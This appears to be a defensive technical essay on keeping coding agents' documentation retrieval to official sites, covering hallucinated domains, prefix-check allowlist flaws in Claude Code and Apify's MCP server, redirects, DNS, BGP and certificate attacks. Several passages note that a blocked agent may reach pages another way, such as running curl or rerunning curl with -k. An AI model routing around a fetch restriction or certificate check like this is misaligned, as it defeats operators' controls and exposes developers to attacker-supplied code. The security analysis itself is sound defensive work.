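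The remaining option is to let a model or a search engine find the site. Netcraft tested this by asking a model from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, in ordinary language, where to log in to 50 brands. The answers contained 97 different domains. The brands owned 64 of them, another 28 were unregistered, parked or empty, and 5 belonged to unrelated businesses. Netcraft counted distinct domains rather than answers, so the results don't support its conclusion that more than one user in three could end up on the wrong site. A correct domain that the model gave twenty times counts the same as a wrong one it gave once. The true error rate for users was therefore probably lower, at least for large brands. The model did worse on smaller banks and credit unions than on global companies, and it would probably do worse on small software publishers too.

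Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, ran a much larger test, giving 685,339 prompts about 913 brands to two small commercial models released in 2025. The models produced 2.1 million distinct addresses. About 37% of the addresses led nowhere, and threat databases already listed 0.6% as malicious. Unit 42 designed the prompts to make the models invent addresses, for example by exploiting their tendency to accept a question's premise, so 37% isn't an estimate for everyday use.

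Unit 42's headline number is 250,000 invented, unregistered domains that an attacker could buy. I can't reconcile this with the rest of its results. Half of the dead addresses were made-up pages on real domains, and another 40% were made-up subdomains of real domains. Only 11%, or about 88,000 addresses, used an invented domain, so they can't contain 250,000 different domains. Even the lower number would give attackers many domains to buy.

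Some of these names have since become real phishing sites. Criminals registered one domain imitating a postal service's marketplace 23 days after Unit 42's models first produced it, and another imitating a postal app after 51 days. The criminals may not have got these names from a model, since in another case someone registered a fake bank domain 11 months before the models produced the same name. Models and criminals may just produce the same plausible names independently. Either way, a documentation tool that guesses one of these names connects to the criminal's server.

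Asking a model to check a name works better than it may seem. Mashood and Nabeel (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?*, tested four models from Google and Anthropic on 36 brands that phishers often imitate. One task was to list 50 domains belonging to each brand. The best model, working from memory, got 82% right. The worst result was 5%, from a model that made up plausible names after its search tool kept timing out. Listing 50 domains is hard, and a model that had to name only the main site would surely do better.

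In another task, the models had to answer whether a given domain belonged to a given brand. Without tools, they nearly always said no and recognised only 8% to 26% of the brands' own domains. Mashood and Nabeel treat this as a failure because they want to stop security software from blocking brands' own sites. For a documentation tool, the more dangerous error is accepting a domain that doesn't belong to the brand, which the models seldom did even without tools. With web search and access to WHOIS, the public record of who registered a domain, the best model accepted 1 of 1,795 domains that didn't belong to the brand and recognised 80% of those that did.

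That last result is probably inflated. Mashood and Nabeel had used WHOIS records to decide which domains belonged to each brand, so a model with WHOIS access was partly repeating their procedure. Privacy services also hide many registrants. Still, an automated check like this seems useful for catching mistakes in a manually compiled list.

On GitHub, the tool needs the right account name as well as the right host, and models are bad at guessing it. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) reports that models, when tested, almost always named the wrong owner for popular projects created after their training data ended. In 34% to 64% of the owner-and-project pairs, the account they named existed but was unrelated to the project. Models often used the project's name as the account name. An attacker can exploit this without querying a model, by registering an account named after each project on GitHub's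 list of trending repositories.

A tool can refuse to open addresses that the model has guessed. The Claude API's fetch tool, for example, opens only addresses that have already appeared in a user's message, another tool's result or earlier search results. Willison (2025) points out in *Claude API* that many applications paste outside text into the user's message, so the tool accepts addresses from that text too. The restriction also makes the tool depend on search results, and criminals have bought ads that appeared above the genuine results for Claude Code. Search can suggest domains for the list of allowed sites, but a person should confirm each domain once, before the tool starts relying on it.

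### Comparing addresses

Premise 3 looks like a formality, since software is good at comparing text. But two companies got it wrong in the same way.

An address starts with a scheme such as https, followed by the host and then the path. Host names read from right to left, so the owner of acmepay.example controls docs.acmepay.example, but the owner of attacker.example can create docs.acmepay.example.attacker.example. The table shows how two checks treat six addresses when the list contains only docs.acmepay.example. The naive check tests whether the address begins with the text "https://docs.acmepay.example". The better check extracts the host and tests whether it equals the listed name.

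| Address | Who controls the host | Text-prefix check | Host comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| `https://docs.acmepay.example/quickstart` | AcmePay | admits | admits |
| `https://docs.acmepay.example.attacker.example/quickstart` | the attacker | admits | refuses |
| `https://docs.acmepay.example@attacker.example/quickstart` | the attacker | admits | refuses |
| `https://beta.docs.acmepay.example/quickstart` | normally AcmePay | refuses | refuses, unless the entry covers subdomains |
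| `https://docs.acmepay.example/out?to=attacker.example`, which redirects | AcmePay, then the attacker | admits, and misses the second address | admits the first address and refuses the second, if the tool checks again |
| `https://docs.аcmepay.example/quickstart`, where the "а" of "аcmepay" is Cyrillic | the attacker | refuses | refuses |

The address with the "@" exploits an old feature for logging in to websites. Everything between the scheme and the "@" is a user name, and the host comes after it. A person sees AcmePay's name first and may stop reading there, and a prefix check also covers only the start of the address.

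Claude Code has a built-in list of documentation sites that it can fetch from without asking, including docs.python.org and modelcontextprotocol.io. Until version 1.0.111, it tested addresses against this list with `startsWith()`, a standard function that checks whether a text begins with a given string. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-24052 Detail*, an attacker could register a domain like modelcontextprotocol.io.example.com and pass the test. The published description focuses on the risk that Claude Code might send private data to such a site, which explains the severity score of 7.1 out of 10. The agent would also have received whatever the attacker's site sent back. OSV's *GHSA-vhw5-3g5m-8ggf* (2026) notes that users with automatic updates already had the fix when the flaw became public on February 3, 2026.

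In May, GitHub published an advisory about the same error in the MCP server of Apify, a company that sells tools for extracting data from websites. The server has a tool that fetches Apify's documentation, and its list of allowed addresses had two entries, docs.apify.com and crawlee.dev. GCVE's *GHSA-JWP7-WG77-3W9V* (2026) reproduces the faulty line, which checks whether an address starts with either entry. An address at docs.apify.com.evil.com passed this check, and the tool converted the attacker's page to Markdown and gave all of it to the model. The address docs.apify.com@evil.com also passed, though the advisory doesn't establish whether the underlying software would then open it. Apify fixed the flaw in version 0.9.21. OSV's *CVE-2026-46341* (2026) lists it as medium severity, at 6.1.

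A slash at the end of each stored entry would have stopped every example in the Apify advisory, because a slash ends the host. That would be a fragile repair, though. It depends on nobody ever adding an entry without the slash, and it does nothing about redirects. A sound check has four steps:

1. Parse the address with the same software that will make the request, so that the check and the request can't disagree about which part is the host.
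2. Put the host into a standard form, with lower-case letters and no final dot.
3. Admit the host if it equals a listed name. If an entry is meant to cover subdomains, also admit hosts that end with a dot followed by the listed name.
4. If the server answers with a redirect, start again from step 1 with the new address before reading anything from it.

The dot in step 3 matters because badexample.com also ends with "example.com". Docker's *Fetch Tool*, part of its framework for building agents, documents a very similar check. The check refuses badexample.com when the entry is example.com, strips the final dot from the host, and tests every redirect target before reading data from it. Docker also notes that such a check is limited because it compares only names and doesn't look at where DNS sends them.

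The Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a" look alike but are different characters, so an exact comparison rejects a domain name that swaps one for the other. If a developer pastes the lookalike name into the list of allowed domains, however, the comparison will accept it every time. Anthropic therefore recommends using only ASCII characters, which exclude Cyrillic, for names in the list. It also warns that two programs may convert unusual characters differently, which is another reason to use the same parser for the check and the request.

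Subdomains cause less obvious problems because tools interpret allowlist entries differently. An entry for example.com covers docs.example.com in the allowlists of Anthropic, Docker and GitHub. An entry for *.example.com excludes example.com itself in Docker's tool but includes it in GitHub's workflows. GitHub also gives raw.githubusercontent.com as an example of a name covered by an entry for github.com, although it belongs to a separate domain. Copying a list from one tool to another may therefore change which hosts are allowed. Listing complete host names avoids most of these differences. It also avoids trusting every subdomain the publisher has created, including abandoned ones that a stranger may be able to take over.

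Publishers use redirects for good reasons, most often because a page has moved. But an open redirect forwards visitors to any address that appears in the link, so an attacker can write a link that starts at docs.acmepay.example and ends on the attacker's own server. mcpdoc doesn't follow redirects unless the developer turns them on, which is safe but breaks some legitimate links. Stan Ventures reports that OpenAI cited redirects as a reason not to rely on lists of trusted sites to protect ChatGPT users. That is a strong objection to a list that checks only the first address, but I think it is a weak one if the list checks every address along the way.

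The check also has to cover every other route by which text can reach the agent. Apify's server offered a second tool, for inspecting a page's HTML, that had no allowlist. Claude Code applies its fetch rules to the built-in fetch tool, but Anthropic warns that an agent with permission to run shell commands can still download any page with `curl`, unless those commands run in a sandbox that restricts what they can reach. GitHub's firewall for Copilot doesn't apply to MCP servers. Even without malicious prompting, an agent whose request is blocked may well try another route to finish its task.

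### Official pages from a search provider's store

By default, Codex searches OpenAI's saved pages instead of the live web. A developer can limit the results to docs.acmepay.example, but the text still comes from OpenAI. Under a strict reading of the rule, that text is a copy and the tool should refuse it.

I think an exception is reasonable here. A developer who uses OpenAI's agent already relies on OpenAI for the model that writes the code, so using a page OpenAI has saved requires little additional trust, unlike using an outsider's mirror. Live pages also have risks. *Indexed Web Search* reports that the security company Cymulate showed in May 2026 that a crafted web page could make Codex run an attacker's code on Windows.

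The saved text may be out of date. OpenAI's *Offline web search in ChatGPT* warns that results may not show when OpenAI saved the page, and that a request for a specific address fails if the page isn't in the store. In a related article, OpenAI advises against using the feature for work that needs real-time information or evidence fit for an audit. If an attacker poisons the publisher's live page, a copy saved the day before is still clean, but a copy saved during the attack stays poisoned even after the publisher repairs the site.

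It would also be a mistake to treat the store as a filter, because OpenAI says only that saved pages reduce exposure to injected instructions and that users should still treat the results as untrusted. Vaughan describes the store's contents as curated, and *Indexed Web Search* describes them as sanitised, but both descriptions are stronger than OpenAI's claim.

In Codex, an empty list of allowed domains permits every domain, and giving the agent full access to the computer also switches its search from saved pages to live ones. Without a list, the agent therefore reads the least controlled text when it has the most power to act on it. Codex version 0.142 added an intermediate mode, indexed search, which is meant to give fresher results than saved pages without going fully live.

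The Claude API's fetch tool keeps copies too, but it reports when each page was retrieved, and according to Anthropic newer versions can skip the stored copy. This suggests that a saved page is fine for learning how AcmePay's refunds work, but that the tool should fetch the live page for an install command or instructions on handling a secret key.

### Lists that stop data from leaking

Many products use the phrase "allowed domains" for a list meant to stop an agent from sending private data to a stranger. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) deals with one such leak, in which an attacker gets the agent to put secrets in a web address. A list for documentation is instead meant to limit whose text the agent may rely on.

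The domains an agent's commands may contact often differ from the domains it should trust for documentation. A coding agent has to reach registry.npmjs.org to install npm packages, so its commands need access to that domain. But the domain shouldn't be on a list of trusted documentation, because anyone can publish a package there along with a page describing it. GitHub states that its Copilot firewall exists to manage the risk of leaks, and the firewall's recommended list includes package registries for twelve programming languages. The list is sensible for that purpose but would be a very poor guide to which documentation to trust.

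Codex keeps the two lists separate. One limits web search, and the other, described in *Securing Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026), limits outgoing connections from the commands the agent runs. Claude Code partly merges them, because a rule that lets the fetch tool read a domain also lets sandboxed shell commands contact it. A developer who only wants the agent to read a site may therefore also be letting those commands send data to it.

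OpenAI's defence against data leaks does not check whether a page is honest. As Embrace The Red describes it, OpenAI runs a crawler that visits public web pages, and ChatGPT opens an address freely if the crawler has already come across it. An address that was already public can't contain a secret from the current conversation. However, a malicious install guide that the crawler has visited would also pass.

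A list of allowed domains that prevents data leaks is also harder to write well than one that limits retrieval to documentation. PromptArmor gives the example of docs.google.com, where an attacker can create a form that the agent submits data to just by opening a link. Willison calls choosing domains that can't leak data "a tricky proposition". A publisher's documentation site is a fairly good candidate for both lists, since it seldom gives outsiders a way to read what visitors send.

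### What the restriction costs

Some publishers have poor documentation or none. A small library may have a two-line README on GitHub, while the only good explanation is on somebody's blog. Even a large publisher may never mention a bug that its users worked around years ago in a forum. The Claude API's fetch tool also can't read some official pages because they are built with JavaScript in the visitor's browser.

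A refusal doesn't make the agent safe by itself, because the agent may then answer from memory. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (Li and Gao, 2025) reports that four GPT and Llama models, given more than 439,000 programming prompts, all invented packages, web domains and GitHub accounts that an attacker could then register. An agent that can't read AcmePay's page and guesses the package name may do more damage than one that reads a decent tutorial. The tool should therefore report a refusal clearly, and the agent should pass it on to the developer instead of guessing.

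Developers also have to keep the list up to date. Companies launch products under new names, buy other companies along with their domains, and quietly abandon old domains. Mashood and Nabeel note that no public registry records which domains belong to which brand, and that genuine domains can look fake. Microsoft owns microsoft365.com and PayPal owns paypal-prepaid.com, which both resemble names that phishers choose. An organisation can have one team maintain the list for everyone, and Codex lets administrators distribute such a list to all their developers.

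People are tempted to loosen the rule when it causes too many refusals. Stan Ventures reports that OpenAI also worried about the friction strict lists cause. In mcpdoc, an asterisk allows every domain, and adding github.com to a list takes a few seconds. For organisations that forbid web access, Vaughan suggests turning off Codex's search and using Context7 instead, which replaces the open web with a third-party index.

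The drawbacks are small for AcmePay, since the list needs only one entry. For a hobby project that depends on a dozen obscure libraries, I expect a strict list would soon become impractical. A workable compromise is to apply the rule to services that handle money, logins or secret keys, and let the agent read more widely for everything else, provided that someone reviews any install command it finds.

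Outdated entries in the list are a greater risk than missing ones. When an entry is missing, the tool refuses the request, so the developer notices and can fix the list in a minute. An entry for a domain the publisher has given up causes no error, and if a stranger registers that domain, the tool will accept the stranger's pages as official.

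## DNS and certificate failures

Premise 4 is that the connection reaches the publisher's server. The connection can go to the wrong machine even if the developer's list contains only docs.acmepay.example and the tool's address check has no faults. The certificate check usually stops attackers who only redirect the connection, but if they also get a certificate for the domain, a documentation tool has almost no way to notice.

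### Who answers for a name

AcmePay registered acmepay.example through a registrar, a company that sells domain names. In its registrar account, AcmePay chose its name servers, the machines that answer queries about its domain. The registrar passed this choice to the registry, which manages domain names ending in .example. The registry's record of those name servers is called the delegation, and whoever can change it controls the whole domain.

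A resolver with no saved answer for docs.acmepay.example first queries a root server, which refers it to the registry's servers. Those refer it to AcmePay's name servers, which return the address. The resolver saves the address for as long as AcmePay's settings allow, which may be a few minutes or a day. Saving answers makes DNS fast, but a false answer can also stay in the resolver until it expires.

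The original DNS protocol has no protection against tampering. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) notes that any machine along the way can read a query or alter the response unnoticed, and that about 60% of the queries to Cloudflare's public resolver, 1.1.1.1, still arrive unencrypted. Encryption protects the exchange only as far as the resolver, so the developer still gets a wrong answer if the resolver holds one.

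### How an authority checks a domain

Before a certificate authority signs a certificate for docs.acmepay.example, it has to check that the applicant controls that name. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* list the permitted checks. The Forum is a voluntary group of certificate authorities and software makers, and its rules bind an authority only because browser and operating system makers enforce them. A typical check runs as follows:

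1. AcmePay's server creates a pair of keys and requests a certificate for docs.acmepay.example.
2. The authority replies with a random value.
3. AcmePay puts the value in a file at a fixed path on the site, or in a DNS record.
4. The authority looks up the name, fetches the file or record and compares the value.
5. If the values match and AcmePay's DNS records don't forbid it, the authority signs the certificate.

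Software usually checks domain control and issues the certificate automatically. The certificate authority may fetch the validation file over plain HTTP because, as Princeton CITP's *Attackers exploit fundamental flaw in the web's security to steal $2 million* points out, the site may be getting its first certificate. A DNS record can prove control of a host and every name beneath it, whereas a file proves control of only that host.

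The certificate authority checks only that the applicant can change what appears at AcmePay's domain, not that the applicant is AcmePay. The certificate therefore depends on DNS and the network, whose weaknesses it is supposed to compensate for. The arrangement works because the authority does its own lookup from somewhere else, so a false DNS answer helps an attacker get a certificate only if it reaches the authority, not just the developer.

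| Failure | What the attacker controls | Can the attacker get a valid certificate? | What a careful client notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned resolver | the answers one group of users receives | no | a certificate error |
| Stolen registrar account | the delegation, for everyone | yes | nothing |
| Hijacked network route | the path to AcmePay's server | yes, if the authority's traffic takes the false route too | an error, or nothing if the attacker has the certificate |
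| Abandoned subdomain | the server that a forgotten DNS record points to | yes, for that subdomain | nothing |
| Certificate issued in error | a certificate, but not yet any traffic | already has one | nothing, unless it distrusts that authority or requires public logging |

### A poisoned resolver

A poisoned resolver gives out false addresses, which attackers sometimes plant through a software flaw. Senki's *CVE-2025-40778* describes such a flaw in BIND 9, a widely used resolver program, which accepted records that the responding name server had no authority to supply. Someone running a malicious name server could plant false records for any domain with as few as one or two packets. Resolvers behind company firewalls had the flaw too. The attack requires the resolver to query the malicious server, which happens when any program on the network looks up a domain name the attacker controls.

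Replacing the resolver is often simpler. Microsoft's *SOHO router compromise leads to DNS hijacking and adversary-in-the-middle attacks* (2026) reports that Forest Blizzard, a group within Russian military intelligence, has done this since at least August 2025. The group broke into home and small-office routers and changed their DNS settings. Computers normally take these settings from the router, so thousands of them began sending every lookup to the group's servers. Microsoft counted more than 200 affected organisations and 5,000 consumer devices, and Krebs on Security (2026) puts the number of affected networks at over 18,000. Many programmers work from home behind routers like these.

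Forest Blizzard's servers answered most lookups correctly, and the group only watched. For a few chosen names, including some belonging to Outlook's web version, the servers returned the address of a machine the group controlled. That machine had to present a certificate for a name the group didn't own. It could present a certificate for another name, which wouldn't match, or one the group had signed itself, which no browser trusts. It could also present a copy of the real certificate, since certificates are public, but it couldn't prove that it held the private key. According to Microsoft, victims saw a warning about an invalid certificate, and the group could read their traffic only if they ignored it. The FBI also says the attack depends on users clicking past the error. It reports that the group harvested passwords and login tokens, so some users evidently ignored the warning.

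DNS tampering is much worse when the connection doesn't require a valid certificate. SecurityWeek reports that in 2023 attackers broke into an internet provider and changed its DNS answers for domains that programs used for automatic updates. The programs fetched their updates over plain HTTP and didn't properly check the installers' signatures, so they installed malware. This is the incident in this section closest to a coding agent's situation, because the software fetched and ran files unattended. A documentation tool should therefore refuse plain HTTP addresses, even when the host is on its list.

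### A stolen registrar account

If an attacker changes AcmePay's delegation, every resolver, including those that certificate authorities use, gets the attacker's name servers instead of AcmePay's. Those servers can then return whatever value a certificate authority expects, so the attacker gets a valid certificate for docs.acmepay.example and any other name under the domain. The attacker can also replace any signing keys AcmePay publishes in DNS.

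Curve Finance's *Curve Domain Incident* describes such a hijacking. Curve is a cryptocurrency trading service whose website was then at curve.fi. On the evening of May 12, 2025, attackers got into the systems of Curve's registrar, iwantmyname, and pointed the domain's delegation at their own DNS server. Visitors reached a copy of Curve's home page that asked them to approve transactions from their digital wallets. Curve noticed after about 25 minutes, but the registrar was slow to respond. Curve had to go above the registrar to get the domain taken offline, and still didn't have it back when it published its account.

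Curve found no sign of stolen login details, so the attackers may have broken into the registrar rather than Curve's account. A strong password wouldn't have helped in that case. Curve doesn't mention whether the imitation site had a valid certificate, but the attackers could have requested one as soon as the delegation changed.

Curve then moved its site to curve.finance. A tool whose allowlist included curve.fi but not curve.finance would have accepted the attackers' page and refused the genuine one until somebody edited the list. An attacker can also announce a fake move, so the developer should confirm the new name through a channel that doesn't depend on the old domain.

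### A hijacked route

The internet consists of many separately run networks, whose routers use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which blocks of IP addresses they can deliver to. BGP by itself doesn't verify these announcements. In a route hijack, a network announces somebody else's addresses and receives their traffic. DNS still gives the developer's machine the correct address, but packets sent to that address arrive at the wrong computer.

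In 2022, attackers used a route hijack to steal more than $2 million from users of KLAYswap, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange, according to APNIC's *What can be learned from BGP hijacks targeting cryptocurrency services?* (2022). Internet Society's *KlaySwap* explains that the exchange loaded a JavaScript file from developers.kakao.com because it used a service from KakaoTalk, a messaging app. The attackers hijacked the route to that host rather than attacking KLAYswap's own servers, then asked the certificate authority ZeroSSL for a certificate for the host. The false route sent ZeroSSL's check to the attackers' server, which returned the expected value. With a valid certificate, the attackers could serve their own version of the file over an apparently secure connection.

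developers.kakao.com is the kind of host that belongs on a documentation allowlist. A tool that followed every recommendation in the previous section would still have accepted text from the attackers' server throughout the two-hour attack.

The Record's *KLAYswap crypto users lose funds after BGP hijack* reports that the attackers sent the malicious file only to KLAYswap's users. This made the attack harder to catch, because nothing looked wrong on other sites that used the same file. An attacker could similarly send a false install command only to requests that look as if they come from coding agents, while AcmePay's staff would see a normal page in their browsers. KLAYswap also told users to clear their browser caches in case the malicious file was still there. A documentation tool that saves pages could likewise still hold a false page after the route is back to normal.

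Route hijacks still happen. APNIC's *RPKI vs social engineering* (2026) describes one from July 2025 against LACNIC, which allocates internet addresses in Latin America and the Caribbean. The first sign was a user whose email wasn't getting through. The team assumed this was a routine fault and planned to look at it the next day, but a closer check showed that unauthorised networks were announcing some of LACNIC's addresses.

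### An abandoned subdomain

An attacker can sometimes take over a subdomain without breaking into anything. Suppose AcmePay tested a new manual at beta.docs.acmepay.example, on a server it rented from a cloud company under the label "acmepay-beta". The subdomain's DNS record pointed to that label. After the test, AcmePay closed the cloud account but forgot to delete the record. If the cloud company lets customers choose their own labels and doesn't reserve old ones, a stranger can open an account, claim "acmepay-beta" and receive all the subdomain's traffic. The stranger can also get a valid certificate for the subdomain by putting a certificate authority's random value on the server.

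A client can't detect this, because the stranger passes every technical test for control of the name. Checking from several locations doesn't help, since they all reach the same server. AcmePay can prevent the problem by deleting the DNS record before it gives up the server, and by regularly checking old records. An allowlist of complete host names blocks such a subdomain unless the abandoned name is itself on the list, which can happen if AcmePay has moved its manual elsewhere.

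### A certificate issued in error

Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina CA, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates covering 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public resolver, without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said it had entered the wrong addresses while testing its systems. Most of the domain names in the certificates weren't registered, so Cloudflare concluded that Fina hadn't properly checked control of them.

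Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. An attacker would have needed the private key, a way to intercept traffic to 1.1.1.1, and a victim whose software trusted Fina. Windows trusted it by default, but Apple, Android, Chrome and Mozilla didn't. Many programming tools use Mozilla's list of authorities, so a documentation tool on a Windows machine might have rejected a certificate that Windows accepted. Even with all three, the attacker could have imitated only a resolver. A false address for docs.acmepay.example would still have led to a certificate error, as it did for Forest Blizzard's victims.

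Zhang (2025) reported the certificates to a public mailing list in *Incident Report* on September 3, 2025, more than 18 months after the first was issued. Three were still valid that day. Two earlier reports to Cloudflare had been lost. One certificate from May was usable for over three months before Fina revoked it.

Fina's mistake was probably harmless, but Cloudflare points out that one misbehaving certificate authority is enough to put everyone at risk. A client normally accepts a certificate for any name from any authority it trusts, so AcmePay can choose its own authority carefully and still suffer from the failure of one it has never dealt with. In 2011, an attacker broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of fraudulent certificates.

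### What the rules require in December 2026

The Forum has tightened its rules considerably since KLAYswap. Authorities now have to repeat their checks from several places, because a false route often affects only part of the internet. Since June 15, 2026, an authority has needed at least four remote locations besides its main one, and on December 15 the minimum rises to five. The remote locations have to be at least 500 km apart, and those that confirm the result have to be in the service regions of at least two regional internet registries. One remote location may disagree, so with four, an attacker has to deceive the main location and three others.

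Checking from several locations works better against some hijacks than others. If the attacker announces a block of addresses the same size as the real one, some networks accept the false route and others don't, depending largely on where they are, so the authority will often get different results from different locations. But routers prefer announcements for smaller blocks, so an attacker who announces a smaller block than the real network does can draw traffic from nearly everywhere. The authority then reaches the same false site from every location. The Forum says only that the checks can improve protection against hijacks that announce blocks of the same size. Whether they would have stopped the KLAYswap attackers depends on how far the false route spread.

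Network operators can limit the spread of hijacked routes with the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI). The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed statement of which network may announce it, and other networks can then discard announcements that contradict the statement. Cloudflare says growing adoption has made far-reaching hijacks harder. The CA/Browser Forum recommends, but doesn't require, that a certificate authority's remote locations use networks that filter this way.

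**DNSSEC** adds signatures to DNS records. Starting from the root, each level of the directory authenticates the keys of the level below, so a resolver that checks the signatures can reject a forged answer. Certificate authorities have had to check these signatures from their main location since March 15, 2026, and they must not treat a failed check as permission to issue. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC100* (2026) clarifies that checking at the remote locations is optional. That seems acceptable, because an attacker who deceives only the remote locations can't pass the check at the main one.

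Domain owners have to turn DNSSEC on, and in *Discussion Period Begins*, Wilson (2025) claims a benefit only for domains that have adopted and properly configured it. DNSSEC wouldn't have helped Kakao, whose DNS answers were correct. It also may not help after a domain is stolen through its registrar, since an attacker who can change the delegation can usually also remove or replace the key that goes with it.

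**CAA records** are DNS entries in which a domain's owner names the authorities that may issue certificates for it. Authorities have had to obey them since 2017. A basic record keeps other authorities from issuing certificates by mistake, provided they follow the rules, but an attacker can still apply to the authority that AcmePay uses. A newer extension lets AcmePay also specify its own customer account at that authority and the type of check the authority may use. The authority then refuses a route hijacker who applies from a different account, even if he passes the random-value test.

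Combined with DNSSEC, which stops an attacker from forging the CAA record, the RFC 8657 extension is probably AcmePay's best protection against a KLAYswap-style attack. Some certificate authorities don't have to honour the extension until March 15, 2027. Red Sift's *ACME CAA extensions RFC 8657* says that Chrome's policy has required support since February 2026, but that authorities hesitate to commit to a feature before the CA/Browser Forum's rules include it. AcmePay should ask its authority whether it honours the extension before relying on it. An attacker who controls the registrar account can also evade this protection by writing his own CAA record.

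Certificate authorities are also still allowed to confirm control of a domain by sending a code to certain email addresses or phone numbers. Dickson (2025), in *Voting Period Begins*, proposed phasing out these methods, and the Forum agreed. The phone checks end in March 2027 and the last email checks end a year later. Until then, someone who can read the right mailbox at AcmePay may be able to get a certificate without access to its servers.

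**Certificate Transparency** makes bad certificates easier to find, though it doesn't prevent them. Several organisations, including Cloudflare, run public logs of certificates, and many browsers reject any certificate that lacks proof that at least two logs have received it. AcmePay can watch the logs for its own domain names and report any certificate it didn't request. Fina's certificates were discovered this way.

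Certificate logs help only if somebody monitors them, though. Cloudflare runs both a log and a service that alerts customers to suspicious certificates, yet it missed all twelve that affected its own systems. Its system didn't raise alerts for certificates covering numerical addresses, it received too many alerts to review by hand, and it had left alerts off for some domains. A company with three hostnames should find monitoring much easier, but an alert that somebody reads the next morning is still too late for an attack that lasts two hours.

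Cloudflare adds that most DNS clients, unlike browsers, don't require proof that a certificate was logged. Command-line programs and the programming libraries that documentation tools use generally don't either. Such a tool would accept an unlogged certificate that a browser would reject, and AcmePay wouldn't find that certificate in the logs.

**Shorter lifetimes** limit how long a bad certificate stays useful. The CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted TLS Server Certificates* (2026) set the schedule below. Certificate authorities may also reuse an old domain check when they issue a new certificate, so the last column adds the reuse period to the certificate lifetime.

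| Certificates issued from | Longest lifetime | Oldest check an authority may reuse | Longest time from check to expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 15, 2026 | 200 days | 200 days | 400 days |
| March 15, 2027 | 100 days | 100 days | 200 days |
| March 15, 2029 | 47 days | 10 days | 57 days |

The last column matters after a theft like Curve's because an attacker who controls a domain for one evening can pass the certificate authority's check, lose the domain, and later request another certificate using the same check. The attacker would still need to intercept traffic to use it. The owner can make this harder by revoking every unfamiliar certificate in the logs and publishing a strict CAA record, which the authority has to check again before it issues another certificate. Shorter lifetimes don't protect an agent during the first few hours, when it is most likely to retrieve the false page.

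### When the client doesn't check

All of these defences depend on the tool checking the certificate and stopping if something is wrong, but developers can easily turn the check off. The switch is `-k` in `curl` and `verify=False` in a popular Python library. In Node.js, the setting `NODE_TLS_REJECT_UNAUTHORIZED=0` turns off checking for nearly every connection a program makes. Many MCP servers run on Node.js, and a developer who adds that setting to a server's configuration to get past one error may leave it there for years. The connection is still encrypted, but the program no longer verifies who is at the other end, so a poisoned resolver is enough to deliver a false page.

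The incidents in this section affected webmail users, cryptocurrency traders and programs looking for updates, not documentation tools or MCP servers. But the Forest Blizzard campaign relied on a person ignoring a certificate warning, and a coding agent can do the equivalent by rerunning a `curl` command with `-k`. An agent might do this to finish its task, because most certificate errors have innocent causes, such as an expired certificate or a wrong clock, and forum answers often recommend the switch. Older versions of `curl` also mentioned it in the error message. Shorter certificate lifetimes may lead agents to use it more often, since a site that has to renew eight times a year has more chances to forget.

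Company networks are another common source of errors. Many employers run a proxy that decrypts web traffic to inspect it, much as GitHub's workflow firewall does when it filters by path. The proxy fetches the page from docs.acmepay.example and passes it on under a new certificate that the proxy has signed. Browsers accept this certificate because the employer installs the proxy's certificate authority on every work computer. A tool that uses its own list of authorities rejects the certificate and reports an error on every site. The right fix is to add the employer's authority to the tool's list, which Node.js and Python both allow. Turning off certificate checking is quicker and also removes the error, but the tool can then no longer detect a forged certificate.

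Behind such a proxy, the tool doesn't receive AcmePay's certificate and relies on the proxy to check it. If the proxy checks certificates poorly, every agent in the company is exposed, and no setting on the developer's machine will reveal the problem. But a proxy that checks them properly continues to do so even when an agent uses `-k`, so the agent's mistake exposes only the connection inside the company.

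For a developer without such a proxy, the documentation tool should not let the model turn off certificate checks. If a check fails, the tool should return an error instead of the page, and it shouldn't fall back to plain HTTP. The agent can still open a shell and run `curl -k`, so its instructions should tell it to stop at a certificate error and report it. Such an instruction is weaker than a technical block, but a rule that forbids the text `curl -k` is easy to get around with a few lines of Python. Limiting which hosts the shell can contact doesn't solve the problem if docs.acmepay.example is allowed, because the false server answers to that name.

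## When the official site itself is compromised

An attacker who can change a page on AcmePay's real server can insert a malicious install command, and HTTPS will deliver it intact from the correct address with a genuine certificate. No check on the connection can test premise 5, that the server returns what the publisher approved.

### How a page gets published

AcmePay's writers keep the documentation as Markdown files in a repository that records every change. A writer proposes an edit (a "pull request" on GitHub), and a colleague reviews it and merges it into the approved text. A build program turns the Markdown into web pages. It may also produce the plain Markdown versions and the llms.txt file that agents read.

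AcmePay uses a documentation host, a company that builds the site and serves it at docs.acmepay.example. Readers often reach the host through a content delivery network (CDN), whose servers around the world keep copies of the pages. The CDN needs a valid certificate for the domain to answer HTTPS requests, so it holds one.

| Stage | Who could alter the text | Does AcmePay's repository show the change? |
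|---|---|---|
| Source repository | staff with write access, a thief with their credentials, or the company that stores the repository | yes |
| Review | an outsider whose harmful edit the reviewer merges | yes, as an approved edit |
| Build | whoever controls the build program or a package it depends on | usually not |
| Documentation host | the host's staff, an intruder, or sometimes another customer | no |
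| CDN | the CDN's staff, or an intruder in AcmePay's CDN account | no |

Because all these changes happen before the page leaves a server that legitimately answers for docs.acmepay.example, the tool's address and certificate checks pass every time. AcmePay can compare the live pages with the approved text to find changes that aren't in its repository, but this fails if the attacker shows the false page only to chosen visitors, as the KLAYswap attackers did.

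A breach at a documentation host can spread to its customers' repositories, because the host needs access to them. In *The Mintlify breach and modern supply chains*, Gray and Boileau discuss an earlier breach in which Mintlify lost GitHub tokens, the keys that give a program such access. If a stolen token permits changes, the thief can edit the source itself.

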